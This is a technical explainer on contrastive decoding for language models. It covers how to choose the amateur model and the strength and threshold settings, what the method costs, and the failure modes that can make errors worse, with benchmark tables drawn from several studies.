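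The threshold also switches the contrast off wherever the expert is confident. At α = 0.1, if the top token has a probability above 91%, no other token can have even a tenth of that probability, so the top token is chosen whatever the amateur's logits are. This protects easy tokens such as the second half of "unicorn", which score poorly on contrast alone because both models predict them well.

### From repetitive text to reasoning errors

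Li and colleagues wanted to improve long, open-ended text such as stories and news articles. Searching for the most probable continuation tends to produce loops, while sampling tends to drift off topic. In their Wikipedia data, repetitive text had an average log probability of −0.79 per token, compared with −3.20 for human text, so a search for high probability favours repetition. The log of the ratio of the expert's probability to the amateur's reverses this order, averaging 0.21 for repetitive text and 0.62 for human text.

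Their method therefore scores each token that passes the threshold by this log ratio alone, log e − log a. It uses beam search, which keeps several partial texts (here five) and extends the best ones. With OPT-13B (13 billion parameters) as the expert and OPT-125M as the amateur, the method scored 0.94 on MAUVE for news. Always taking the most probable token scored 0.30, and nucleus sampling, which samples from the smallest set of tokens that holds 95% of the probability, scored 0.92. The difference from nucleus sampling was clearer to human readers, who judged the contrastive text more coherent 2.6 times as often as the nucleus-sampled text.

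O'Brien and Lewis applied the idea to reasoning problems, where the goal is a correct answer and repetition matters less. Their formula keeps the threshold but adds a strength parameter β, so the expert's own preferences still affect the ranking. As β grows, the ranking approaches that of the original method.

The two forms can pick different tokens. Suppose the expert gives one token a probability of 0.60 and another 0.06, while the amateur gives them 0.50 and 0.01. Both tokens pass the threshold. The expert-to-amateur ratios are 1.2 and 6, so the original form picks the second token, although the expert gives it only a tenth of the first token's probability. With β = 0.5, the scores before rescaling are 0.66 and 0.15, so the other form picks the first. Picking the second token may be fine in a story, where many continuations are acceptable, but it is risky in a calculation.

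Papers write the strength β in different ways, so their settings are easy to misread. Liu and colleagues call it α. Others score tokens by log e − λ log a. For λ below 1, this ranks tokens in the same order as β = λ / (1 − λ), so λ = 0.1 corresponds to β = 0.11 and λ = 1/3 to β = 0.5. The original form has λ = 1, which no finite β can match.

### Which tasks gained in 2023

O'Brien and Lewis used Meta's first-generation LLaMA models without instruction tuning (training to follow requests). The amateur had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on the same data as the experts. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems that the three smaller experts solved with greedy decoding.

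| | 7B expert | 13B expert | 30B expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 10.7 | 17.0 | 35.2 |
| β = 0.25 | 11.5 | 21.0 | 40.0 |
| β = 0.5 | 13.6 | 22.9 | 43.4 |
| β = 1 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 42.0 |

All three did best at β = 0.5, and none did worse at β = 1 than with no contrast. The 65B expert's score rose from 51.0% to a peak of 57.7% at β = 0.25, then fell to 44.6% at β = 1. Differences of less than a point mean little, because the same paper reports both 13.6% and 14.3% for the 7B expert at β = 0.5.

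Gains on other tasks were less consistent. These are results for the 65B expert:

| Task | Expert alone | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, majority vote over 20 samples | 68.0 | 74.0 |
| ASDiv, word problems | 67.2 | 71.9 |
| SVAMP, word problems | 69.1 | 67.8 |
| MATH, competition problems | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| Arithmetic expressions without text | 58.4 | 57.6 |
| StrategyQA, multi-step questions | 69.5 | 71.5 |
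| CommonsenseQA | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible ending | 84.2 | 87.4 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 63.5 | 63.4 |
| OpenBookQA, factual recall | 60.0 | 57.8 |
| TriviaQA, factual recall | 72.2 | 69.9 |

HellaSwag and MMLU are two of eight multiple-choice tests. The paper reports an average gain of 2.5 points across all eight, but the individual scores in its table average to a gain of only 1.1 points.

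The first row shows that contrast and voting can work together. With voting over several samples, the threshold alone (β = 0) gave no benefit, so the gain came from the subtraction. Voting alone raised GSM8K accuracy from 51.0% to 68.0%, more than contrast alone did, but it required 20 complete answers.

To see which mistakes changed, O'Brien and Lewis read 100 GSM8K answers from each method. Contrast reduced misunderstandings of the question from 24 to 21 and missing steps from 22 to 20, but arithmetic slips rose from 4 to 8. These counts are too small to establish much on their own, but the test on bare arithmetic also showed a slight loss. In a much larger set of sampled answers, contrast reduced copying from the question, which a weak model plausibly does more.

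Contrastive decoding gave no consistent benefit when the prompt did not ask for chain-of-thought reasoning (written intermediate steps). Without it, the expert solved only about 13.5% of GSM8K problems. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that the task had become too hard for the expert, which left too small a gap between the models to exploit, and they explain the MATH results similarly. In terms of the sign test, this means the amateur's log loss is not far enough above the expert's.

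The pattern broadly fits the condition that the amateur's errors should be larger versions of the expert's. Copying and skipping steps are general errors that become less common as models improve, while factual errors are more specific. A small model may be as accurate as the expert on a common fact and wrong about a rare one in an unrelated way, so subtracting its outputs removes good evidence or adds noise. This is an inference from the scores, because the study did not measure how the two models' errors overlap.

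### Choosing the amateur

The original advice was to use the smallest model in the expert's family as the amateur. When Li and colleagues tried all pairings of GPT-2 models, the largest expert with the smallest amateur produced the best text. But an amateur can be too weak. A trigram model, which predicts each token from the previous two, gave a MAUVE score of only 0.73, because its mistakes do not resemble the expert's.

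At the other end, an amateur can be too good. With LLaMA-65B as the expert, a fully trained 7B amateur lowered GSM8K accuracy from 51.0% to 49.9%. However, size was not the cause. O'Brien and Lewis also tried the same 7B model from earlier in its training, and it worked as well as the 1.5B amateur:

| Amateur for LLaMA-65B | GSM8K accuracy at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0 |
| 1.5B, fully trained | 56.8 |
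| 7B, 10% of the way through training | 57.0 |
| 7B, 23% of the way through training | 56.8 |
| 7B, fully trained | 49.9 |

The earlier formula for logit errors gives a possible reason for both limits. At β = 0.5, an amateur whose errors are 1.2 times as large as the expert's helps only if the two models' errors have a correlation above 0.89. If the amateur's errors are twice as large, the correlation only has to be above 0.75, but if they are five or more times as large, no correlation is high enough. The required correlation at this setting is lowest when the amateur's errors are roughly two to three times as large as the expert's.

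Fine-tuning the expert changes the choice of amateur, because a small general-purpose model no longer shares the expert's training. *Enhancing Learned Knowledge in LoRA Adapters Through Efficient Contrastive Decoding* (2025) tested Llama-2 7B after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Accuracy was 27.1% without contrast, 28.4% with a 1.1B amateur and 33.1% with a fine-tuned 7B amateur. The 7B amateur's training probably mattered as well as its size. *EpiCoDe* likewise found that the best amateur for a fine-tuned expert was a closely related model. For fine-tuned models, it can therefore be misleading to treat a large gap in ability as a requirement of contrastive decoding, as *LightReasoner* (2025) does.

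Some tasks may have no suitable amateur. For summarization, Li and colleagues found that using a smaller summarization model as the amateur gave lower scores than subtracting a uniform distribution, which is equivalent to using no amateur. They explain that both models' most probable summaries are already good, so subtraction penalizes good text.

### The amateur's prompt and temperature

The simplest choice is to give both models the same prompt. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues instead made the amateur less coherent by showing it only the last token of the prompt. When readers compared the resulting text with text produced using an amateur that saw the whole prompt, 42% found the restricted version more coherent and 40% preferred the other.

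O'Brien and Lewis tried putting worked examples with wrong answers in the amateur's prompt. Using the 65B expert itself as the amateur with this prompt raised GSM8K accuracy only from 51.0% to 52.0%. In ordinary contrastive decoding, adding the wrong examples to the amateur's prompt reduced the score from 56.8% to 54.7%.

The amateur's temperature has almost the same effect as the contrast strength. Dividing the amateur's logits by 0.5 before the subtraction doubles their weight, while a very high temperature makes the amateur nearly uniform, so the contrast disappears. Li and colleagues got good text with temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5, and used 0.5 for GPT-2 and 1.0 for OPT. The later formula makes a separate amateur temperature unnecessary, so it makes sense to leave it at 1 and tune only β, since tuning both mostly repeats the same search.

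### Choosing β and α

The threshold and the strength work together. Take a token that only just passes the threshold, with α times the probability of the expert's top token. It wins only if its expert-to-amateur ratio exceeds the top token's ratio by a factor of

(1/α)^(1/β)

At α = 0.1, this factor is 10,000 for β = 0.25, 100 for β = 0.5 and 10 for β = 1, whereas in the original form any advantage in the ratio is enough. When β is low, tokens near the threshold therefore rarely win, so moving the threshold changes little. This probably explains why O'Brien and Lewis found results fairly insensitive to α as long as β was below 1.

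Most work uses α = 0.1. Li and colleagues found that it worked across the three kinds of text they tested, and *EpiCoDe* adopted it without further tuning. A higher value is safer for calculations and factual answers because it leaves fewer alternatives to the expert's top choice. A lower value matters mainly for sampling, where any surviving token can be chosen.

β deserves more of the tuning effort. A value of 0.5 worked well in the 2023 tests, but those pairs had very different abilities and came from the same training data. The best value also depends on the task. On HellaSwag, the 65B expert was still improving at β = 1, where it reached 88.0%, while its GSM8K accuracy had already collapsed. Tuning on one task and using the setting on another is therefore unsafe.

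### Evidence from instruction-tuned models

The 2023 results come from models that had not been instruction-tuned, apart from a small test with FLAN-T5. In that test, contrasting an 11B expert with an 80M amateur raised accuracy from 16.4% to 17.4% on GSM8K, which was also in FLAN-T5's training data. O'Brien and Lewis called for tests on larger, tuned models.

The most detailed newer results are in *EpiCoDe*, which started from instruction-tuned models and fine-tuned them further. Besides its main method, it tested plain contrastive decoding, with the fine-tuned model as the expert and its own earlier checkpoint as the amateur. Accuracy improved in 95 of 120 training runs. These are the average changes in percentage points:

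| Model | Law | Mathematics | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | +0.5 | −0.4 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.9 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | +0.9 | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +1.3 | +4.7 | +3.2 |

The gains were largest for the Llama model, which had been trained on the least Chinese text before it was fine-tuned on these Chinese tasks. On the legal questions, contrast helped most with long answers. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 2.0 points on the third of questions with the longest answers, but changed by only −0.2 to +0.5 points on the third with the shortest. Short answers are presumably easier and leave fewer errors to correct.

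Instruction tuning may remove some of the faults that contrastive decoding would correct. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) studied a related technique that contrasts a model's predictions with and without a document. When the document was correct, instruction-tuned models already followed it, so the contrast could add little. On ordinary questions, Mistral-Instruct had its best overall score with plain greedy decoding.

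Liu and colleagues used more recent models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, but they were studying speed. They measured accuracy to check that a faster implementation matched plain contrastive decoding, not to show an improvement over the expert alone.

None of these studies measures whether contrastive decoding makes models that reason at length more accurate. Qwen3-8B can reason this way, but Liu and colleagues tested accuracy only on the Llama pair, with at most 1,024 tokens per answer. The older gains are a poor guide to such models because they came from experts that failed about half of the GSM8K problems or more, often by missing a step or misreading the question. Current models solve most problems of that kind. Contrast could also introduce arithmetic errors at more points in a long chain of reasoning. The method therefore needs testing on complete answers before it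 is used with a reasoning model.

### Several amateurs at once

One amateur may have only some of the expert's faults. *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela, 2025) therefore uses several amateurs and combines them in one of two ways. The first subtracts the average of the amateurs' log probabilities, which amounts to subtracting their log-linear pool. The second penalizes a token in proportion to the number of amateurs that rank it among their top choices, so differences in the amateurs' confidence matter less.

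In theory, averaging several amateurs should help if they share the expert's errors but their other errors are unrelated. Suppose each amateur's errors are three times as large as the expert's and have a correlation of 0.8 with them. With β = 0.5, one amateur reduces the expert's error variance only to 90% of its original value. If the errors the amateurs don't share with the expert are independent of each other, two amateurs reduce it to 50% and three to 36%, but adding more can't reduce it below 9%. Small models trained on the same text probably share more errors with each other than this assumes, so the real benefit should be smaller.

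The experiments, with GPT-2 XL and OPT models as experts, showed a similar levelling off. On news, one, two and three amateurs gave coherence scores of 0.51, 0.55 and 0.57, and MAUVE scores of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92. Human readers preferred the version with several amateurs to ordinary contrastive decoding for coherence in 57.6% of comparisons, but saw no improvement in fluency.

These results probably don't show an advantage over a well-tuned single amateur. Sen and colleagues gave the amateurs a weight of 0.1, equivalent to a β of 0.11 for the averaging version, whereas the original method uses a weight of 1. They describe their set-up as the same as in the original work, but their single-amateur baseline had a coherence of 0.52 on news. Li and colleagues reported 0.69 in the original work, which is higher than the 0.57 that Sen and colleagues achieved with three amateurs.

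A more promising use is to remove a particular style. Replacing one of three ordinary amateurs with a model fine-tuned on informal text raised a formality score for Wikipedia-style text from 0.74 to 0.81 and left the other measures almost unchanged.

### What it costs

Contrastive decoding can add very little arithmetic. A 1.5B amateur adds 2.3% to a 65B expert's operations per token, and O'Brien and Lewis put the total increase at 3.25% after allowing for slightly longer answers. Running time can increase by much more, because even a small model has to run all its layers in sequence for every token.

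In tests by Sen and colleagues, contrastive decoding with one amateur took 2.14 times as long as greedy decoding. With three amateurs, it took 3.65 times as long when averaging and 3.93 times when counting votes. On a modern graphics processor, Liu and colleagues measured 7.0 milliseconds per step for a Llama expert with 8 billion parameters and 3.8 milliseconds for an amateur with 1 billion. For Qwen3, they measured 8.5 milliseconds for an expert with 8 billion parameters and 6.5 milliseconds for an amateur with 1.7 billion.

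Liu and colleagues speed up contrastive decoding with speculative decoding. A very small, fast model, trained to imitate the expert, drafts five tokens. The expert and the amateur each score all five in one pass, and the program accepts the drafted tokens before the first one that the contrastive rule rejects. This keeps the output distribution the same as in ordinary contrastive decoding. The method was on average 1.65 to 1.95 times as fast as ordinary contrastive decoding for the 8B experts, and about twice as fast for a 70B expert with an 8B amateur. The speed-up was smaller at higher contrast strengths because the contrastive rule accepted fewer drafted tokens.

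The expert alone remains faster when it gets the same help. The table compares speeds for the Llama pair, with the contrast strength set to zero so that every method aims at the same output:

| Speed relative to plain contrastive decoding | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Plain contrastive decoding | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expert alone | 1.27 | 1.31 |
| Contrastive decoding with drafting | 1.75 | 1.45 |
| Expert alone with drafting | 2.55 | 1.88 |

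Using the amateur only where it might matter also saves time. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes a variant for audio that applies contrast only when the model's uncertainty exceeds a limit. The plausibility threshold can also save time, without changing the output. If only one token passes the threshold, the program can accept it immediately and let the amateur process it later, together with the next few tokens.

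Some recent work uses contrastive decoding only to generate training text, so the models trained on that text can run alone at normal speed. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) used it to generate text for training models with 100 million parameters. Adding this text to the original data helped most on tasks that require reasoning, while text from ordinary sampling helped more with grammar. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) generated instruction data by contrasting a model with its version from before instruction tuning.

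### Default settings and signs that β is too high

These settings are reasonable starting points:

| Choice | Start with | When to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | The model that would otherwise run alone | If another model alone does better |
| Amateur | A small model from the same family, with the same kind of instruction tuning | For a fine-tuned expert, try an earlier checkpoint from the same fine-tuning |
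| Amateur's prompt and temperature | The same prompt, temperature 1 | Rarely |
| Plausibility threshold α | 0.1 | Raise it if odd tokens appear |
| Contrast strength β | 0.25, then compare 0, 0.1 and 0.5 | Go higher only if accuracy on held-out questions is still rising |
| Picking tokens | Greedy for reasoning | Sample to produce several answers for a vote |

Including β = 0 in the comparison matters because the best setting may be no contrast, which is fairly likely for factual recall, summarization and short answers.

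Several signs suggest that β is too high:

- Halving β improves accuracy on held-out questions.
- Easy questions start to go wrong. When O'Brien and Lewis raised β from 0.5 to 1, the 65B expert fell from 79.0% to 76.9% on the easy part of a science test, while its score on the hard part stayed at about 59.6%.
- Arithmetic slips become more common, even though the reasoning steps are right.
- Many of the chosen tokens have an expert probability only just above the threshold.
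- Raising α from 0.1 to 0.3 changes many answers, which means that the threshold is holding back a contrast that is too strong.

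## Errors that contrastive decoding makes worse

Subtracting an amateur model's predictions helps only if the change from the weaker model to the stronger one is towards the correct answer. In *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) proved that if a token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size, contrastive decoding imitates a much larger model from the same family. The method can therefore fail when real logits depart from this linear trend or when the larger model would be wrong.

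### The larger model that contrast imitates

Chang and colleagues score each token by

expert logit − (1/T) × amateur logit

where T, the amateur's temperature, is above 1. Imagine plotting a token's logit against the logarithm of model size. The amateur and the expert give two points on the plot. Extending a straight line past the expert, by β times the distance between the points, gives expert logit + β × (expert logit − amateur logit), which is the usual contrastive formula. The model at the end of that line has the size

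expert size × (expert size / amateur size)^β, with β = 1/(T − 1)

The score is this larger model's logit multiplied by 1 − 1/T, so sampling from it is like sampling from the larger model at temperature T/(T − 1).

If the expert has 6.9 billion parameters and the amateur has 70 million, the expert is about 99 times as large as the amateur. With T = 2 (β = 1), the imitated model is about 99 times as large as the expert, which is about 680 billion parameters. With T = 3 (β = 0.5), it has about 69 billion. The implied size grows without limit as T approaches 1.

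The theorem explains why the two models should come from one family and be trained on the same data, so that they differ mainly in size. It also explains why small amateurs often work well, since extrapolating from two points is more reliable when they are far apart. And it suggests why too much contrast lowers accuracy. O'Brien and Lewis's 65B expert and 1.5B amateur would together approximate a model of about 430 billion parameters at β = 0.5 and one of 2.8 trillion at β = 1. On GSM8K, accuracy was higher than the expert's at β = 0.5 and lower at β = 1.

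Contrastive decoding's linear extrapolation fails when a token's probability levels off as models grow. Chang and colleagues plotted the probabilities that Pythia models of different sizes gave to each token of "President of the United States Joe Biden". Even the smallest model gave these tokens high probabilities. Contrastive decoding gave them probabilities close to zero at T = 1, and its probabilities at T = 2 were still far from the actual models'.

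Larger models are also not always better. In the OPT family, the 13B model had a higher perplexity than the 6.7B model on four of five question-answering datasets, so perfectly imitating a larger OPT model might have made the results worse.

### Obvious answers lose ground

Chang and colleagues give the example of a question whose clues point to "Bees". Contrastive decoding favors "Invertebrates", which is less accurate because many invertebrates cannot fly. Suppose the expert gives "Bees" a probability of 0.50 and "Invertebrates" 0.15, while the amateur gives them 0.43 and 0.01. Because the amateur also gives "Bees" a high probability, the ratio of expert to amateur probability is only 1.2 for "Bees", compared with 15 for "Invertebrates". At β = 0.5, the scores before rescaling are 0.54 for "Bees" and 0.58 for "Invertebrates", so the worse answer ranks higher. The usual plausibility threshold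 does not prevent this, because the expert gives both answers enough probability to pass it.

Results on QASC, a set of science questions, fit this explanation. Chang and colleagues tested models on these questions with and without the relevant facts in the prompt. Without the facts, contrast lowered the perplexity of the correct answers from 8.13 to 7.74 for Pythia and from 8.09 to 7.93 for OPT. With the facts, which make the answer easier for the amateur too, perplexity barely changed for Pythia (5.70 to 5.69) and rose slightly for OPT (4.99 to 5.04).

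Lower accuracy on easy questions suggests that contrastive decoding is rejecting obvious correct answers. A developer can also list the positions where both models rank the same token first but contrastive decoding picks another. Some of these changes correct an error the models share and others replace an obvious correct answer, so someone has to read a sample of them.

### Rare tokens gain too much

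The plausibility threshold removes nonsense tokens like "xq" in the earlier example, but a rare token that passes the threshold can still get too high a score.

Suppose the expert's top token has a probability of 0.30 and a rare name has 0.04, which is enough to pass a threshold of α = 0.1. The amateur assigns them 0.25 and 0.00001, respectively. At β = 0.5, the top token scores 0.33 and the rare name 2.53. The rare name's score depends heavily on the amateur's probability for it, which training does little to make accurate. If that probability were 0.001 instead, the name would score 0.25, below the top token. Setting a minimum for the amateur's probabilities is therefore a sensible extra precaution.

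*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* shows an extreme case, because it contrasts a model's outputs with and without a document but applies no plausibility threshold. At β = 1, Mistral-7B sometimes produced strings of underscores or fragments of scraped web pages. On questions that the model could answer correctly with or without the document, accuracy was 25%, compared with 81% for a mixture that gave the document-reading model a weight of 0.75.

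Signs of this failure include unusual names, odd formatting and many chosen tokens with an amateur probability close to zero.

### Different training data reverses the amateur's leanings

If the two models were trained on different text, the difference between their outputs reflects the text as well as their ability. Chang and colleagues give the example of an amateur that favors Biden over Trump much more strongly than the expert does. Contrast then favors Trump, even in a sentence about Biden's presidency. If the expert gives Biden a probability of 0.55 and Trump 0.45, and the amateur gives them 0.90 and 0.10, contrast with β = 0.5 raises Trump's probability to 0.69.

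This is a prediction from the theorem, not an experimental result. A developer could easily make the mistake of pairing an older expert with a small amateur trained on more recent data. Subtraction would then penalize up-to-date answers because the amateur assigns them higher probability than the expert does.

A developer can check for this by replacing the amateur with one trained on different data. If the output then shifts away from names, dates or political leanings that the new amateur favors more than the old one did, the contrast is carrying differences between the models' training data into the output.

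### Equal errors remain, with more confidence

For any two tokens, contrast changes the log of their odds to

(1 + β) × expert's log odds − β × amateur's log odds

If both models give a wrong token twice the probability of the right one, subtracting one term from the other leaves the original log odds, so the wrong token stays twice as probable at every β.

Contrastive decoding can raise the probability of a wrong token without changing which token ranks first. Suppose the expert gives the right token, the wrong token and a third token probabilities of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, and the amateur gives them 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40. At β = 0.5, the resulting probabilities are 0.32, 0.64 and 0.04. Contrast lowers the probability of the third token, which makes the model look more certain of the wrong one. A rise in confidence without a change in the answer is therefore a warning sign, especially on questions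 that both models get wrong.

### Errors that are stronger in the expert grow

The most direct way for contrast to do harm is to amplify an error that the expert holds more strongly than the amateur. Suppose the first of three tokens is correct:

| | Correct token | Wrong token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Amateur | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Contrast, β = 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
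| Contrast, β = 1 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.03 |

The amateur assigns the correct token a higher probability than the wrong one, so moving away from the amateur makes the error worse, and the odds against the correct token grow as β increases.

Misleading documents reliably produce this situation. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, models that answered "Paris" to a question about France's capital answered "Lyon" after reading a false document. The models already followed most such documents with ordinary decoding, so there were few correct answers that contrast could make wrong. Llama3-8B's accuracy on these questions fell from 4.5% with ordinary decoding to 0.75% with contrast at β = 1. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that contrast can make an answer more faithful to a document but less true. If a passage contains a wrong date, that date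 may be the token that depends most on the passage.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, found a similar problem in models that read images. They examined cases where the model wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether a particular object was present. In these cases, one method, whose amateur sees only the least informative parts of the image, raised the log odds of "yes" by an average of 1.61, which multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about five.

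### Do errors still grow with model size?

If a large model gives a false claim more probability than a small one does, contrastive decoding with the small model as the amateur will amplify the error. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) found evidence of this pattern using 817 questions about common misconceptions. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but unhelpful description of mirrors, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Subtracting the small model's log-probabilities from the large model's would presumably have favored the superstition.

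That trend has not lasted. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) report that the most capable models now often score highest. They found that even base models seem to improve with size, but were unsure whether this holds for freely written answers. The benchmark is also a doubtful test of contrastive decoding today. *Judging by the cover* reports that a simple classifier reached 68.9% accuracy on the two-option version without seeing the questions, using only surface features such as negation and answer length.

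Some errors grow with capability. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models to forecast simulated epidemics that grew exponentially and then declined. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between general capability and forecast quality was −0.62. When the growth before a similar decline was linear, the correlation was +0.61. More capable models extended the exponential trend too far, which made the upper end of their forecasts much too high. In a comparison of Llama-3.1 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, both larger size and post-training worsened the forecasts. Contrasting the larger model with the smaller one would probably push the forecasts even higher.

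Merrill and colleagues also show that a simple accuracy measure can miss such an error. On long-range forecasts in a simulated strategy game, more capable models were better at predicting whether a value would pass a threshold but worse at predicting its full range.

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for similar reversals in 19 models that read images and text. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons within four model families, the smaller model did clearly better on a type of question. Only 133 of these results were statistically significant before correcting for the number of comparisons, so many could be due to chance. The strongest cases are more convincing. On a jigsaw task, a 4B Qwen3-VL model scored 84% and a 30B model 60%. The smaller model alone was right on 45 of the 150 questions, and the larger alone on 9. The 30B model uses only 3 billion parameters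 at a time, but a 32B model that uses all of its parameters also did much worse than the 4B model.

When a small model outperforms a large one, asking for short answers is sometimes a simpler remedy than changing the amateur. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models and found that small models beat large ones on 7.7% of 1,485 benchmark problems. On those problems, asking for short answers cut the gap from 44.2 to 14.8 percentage points. The original gap is exaggerated because the problems were chosen for the large models' poor results, but the experiment suggests that long answers caused part of it. Contrastive decoding could make this problem worse by strengthening the large model's tendency to elaborate.

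A useful check is to count, for each type of question, how often only the amateur model is right and how often only the expert model is right. Contrastive decoding is risky for types where the amateur's count is higher, even if the expert is better overall.

### Answers of the wrong length

Contrastive decoding applies the same formula to the token that ends an answer as to any other token. It can therefore amplify a small difference between the probabilities that the expert and the amateur give that token, prolonging the answer if the expert's is lower or cutting it short if the expert's is higher.

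*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* found that answers could run too long or stop too early at β = 1. Llama3-8B gave a correct answer and then kept copying from the document, while Qwen2.5-7B shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". The paper counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so some of Llama's apparent errors were correct answers with extra text. Comparing answer lengths with and without contrast reveals these length problems without labels.

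### Extrapolating probabilities across several sizes

Chang and colleagues' remedy, Asymptotic Probability Decoding, uses the models between the amateur and the expert in size. It assumes that each token's probability approaches a limit as models grow, so a trend that is already flattening does not continue forever. The following invented figures extend the "Bees" example:

| | Bees | Invertebrates | All other answers |
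|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Second model | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Third model | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Expert | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Limit of the trend | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Each change is half the size of the one before, so "Invertebrates" levels off at 0.17 and "Bees" stays well ahead.

The method works as follows:

1. Run all the models in the family on a set of texts and record their probabilities for the expert's 20 most probable tokens and a few others.
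2. Use a small neural network to fit an exponential curve to each token's probabilities. The curve flattens out towards a limit as model size increases.
3. Fine-tune the amateur so that subtracting it from the expert produces these limits, with a penalty for changing its logits too much. Steps 2 and 3 happen together.
4. Generate text with the expert and the new amateur, at the same cost as ordinary contrastive decoding.

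For Pythia, Chang and colleagues used seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained the amateur on 1.6% of Wikipedia. The table gives the perplexity of the correct answers, where lower is better:

| | LAMBADA | CommonsenseQA | QASC with facts | QASC without facts | ARC | SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B expert | 2.26 | 8.38 | 5.70 | 8.13 | 4.43 | 8.44 |
| Contrastive decoding | 2.24 | 6.18 | 5.69 | 7.74 | 4.38 | 7.60 |
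| Asymptotic method | 2.13 | 5.88 | 5.02 | 7.77 | 4.31 | 7.38 |
| 12B model alone | 2.19 | 8.14 | 4.78 | 7.61 | 4.06 | 7.90 |

On QASC, the new method improved most over contrastive decoding when the prompt included the facts, as the explanation about obvious answers predicts. Accuracy changed less and was at most 1.4 percentage points higher than with contrastive decoding. Results for OPT and Qwen1.5 were mixed.

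In open-ended writing, contrastive decoding reduced the share of names that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia pages. For OPT, this share fell from 36.0% to 32.3% when the compared texts were similarly varied. However, the share of outputs with severe repetition rose from 2.5% to 5.2%.

The method requires several models of different sizes with similar training. Chang and colleagues did not establish whether the curves fit models after instruction tuning. The method also extrapolates errors that grow with model size, although less steeply than a straight line would.

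### Confidence after contrast

Contrastive decoding can damage calibration even when it leaves every answer unchanged. Suppose the expert model assigns 80% probability to one of two answers and is right 80% of the time, while the amateur model assigns that answer 60%. With β = 1, contrastive decoding raises the probability to 91%. Accuracy stays at 80%, but the average log loss rises from 0.50 to 0.56.

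How a paper writes the formula also affects the result. Chang and colleagues' version with T = 2 ranks tokens in the same order as β = 1 but halves the logits, so in this example it gives 77% instead of 91%.

This difference makes the perplexity results harder to interpret. On CommonsenseQA, contrast lowered the 6.9B model's perplexity from 8.38 to 6.18, while the 12B model alone scored 8.14. Subtracting a 70M model is unlikely to have added so much more knowledge than nearly doubling the expert's size. Chang and colleagues' formula tends to flatten the distribution, which would help an overconfident expert, and they did not adjust the expert's temperature when testing it alone. They also chose the best T using the same questions on which they reported results. For Qwen1.5, contrast had a higher perplexity than the expert alone on all six tests, even at the best T.

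Perplexity also does not measure calibration separately. Anyone who uses the probabilities from contrastive decoding should fit a new temperature on held-out answers, and do the same for the expert model's probabilities before comparing the two.

### Adjusting the strength to the context

A single β does not suit every position, and this problem may grow with model size. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that as Qwen3 models grew, their average disagreement with a stronger model shrank, but the rare large disagreements became more extreme relative to the rest. With a larger amateur, a fixed β may therefore have little effect at most positions and too much at a few.

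A mistake at one of those positions can spread, because both models then read the wrong token as part of the text. Chakrabarti found that an unsupported claim made the next claim more likely to be unsupported too, by a factor that rose from 1.08 to 1.71 with model size. (The larger models were still more accurate overall. On one benchmark, the estimated error rate rose from 63% to 72% over the course of an answer for the smallest model, and from 11% to 28% for the largest.)

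One way to limit the damage is to vary β from token to token. *AdaCAD* (2024) sets it to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is the average KL divergence of each from their midpoint. This is zero when the distributions are identical and has a fixed maximum. In the earlier example of an error that is stronger in the expert, the divergence is only about 0.04, so the wrong token's probability still rises, but from 0.50 to 0.51 instead of 0.59.

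*Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) applies contrast only when the model's confidence is low. *Attention-Guided Reliability Scaling for Contrastive Decoding in Robust Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2026) multiplies the contrast strength by a value between 0 and 1 at each token, because the reliability of noisy audio changes from moment to moment. Both methods can leave the prediction for a token unchanged, but neither can move it towards the amateur model's prediction.

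*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* proposes a method that can. Its Adaptive Regime Routing compares the highest probability in each distribution. If the model with the document is more confident, the method uses contrast; otherwise it mixes the two distributions. The divergence sets the strength, so β ranges from −1 to 1. These are the average percentages of exactly correct answers on five benchmarks:

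| Model | Ordinary decoding | Fixed β = 1 | *AdaCAD* | Adaptive Regime Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 35.4 | 13.2 | 32.1 | 40.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.6 | 16.4 | 34.6 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0 | 13.4 | 41.5 | 44.7 |
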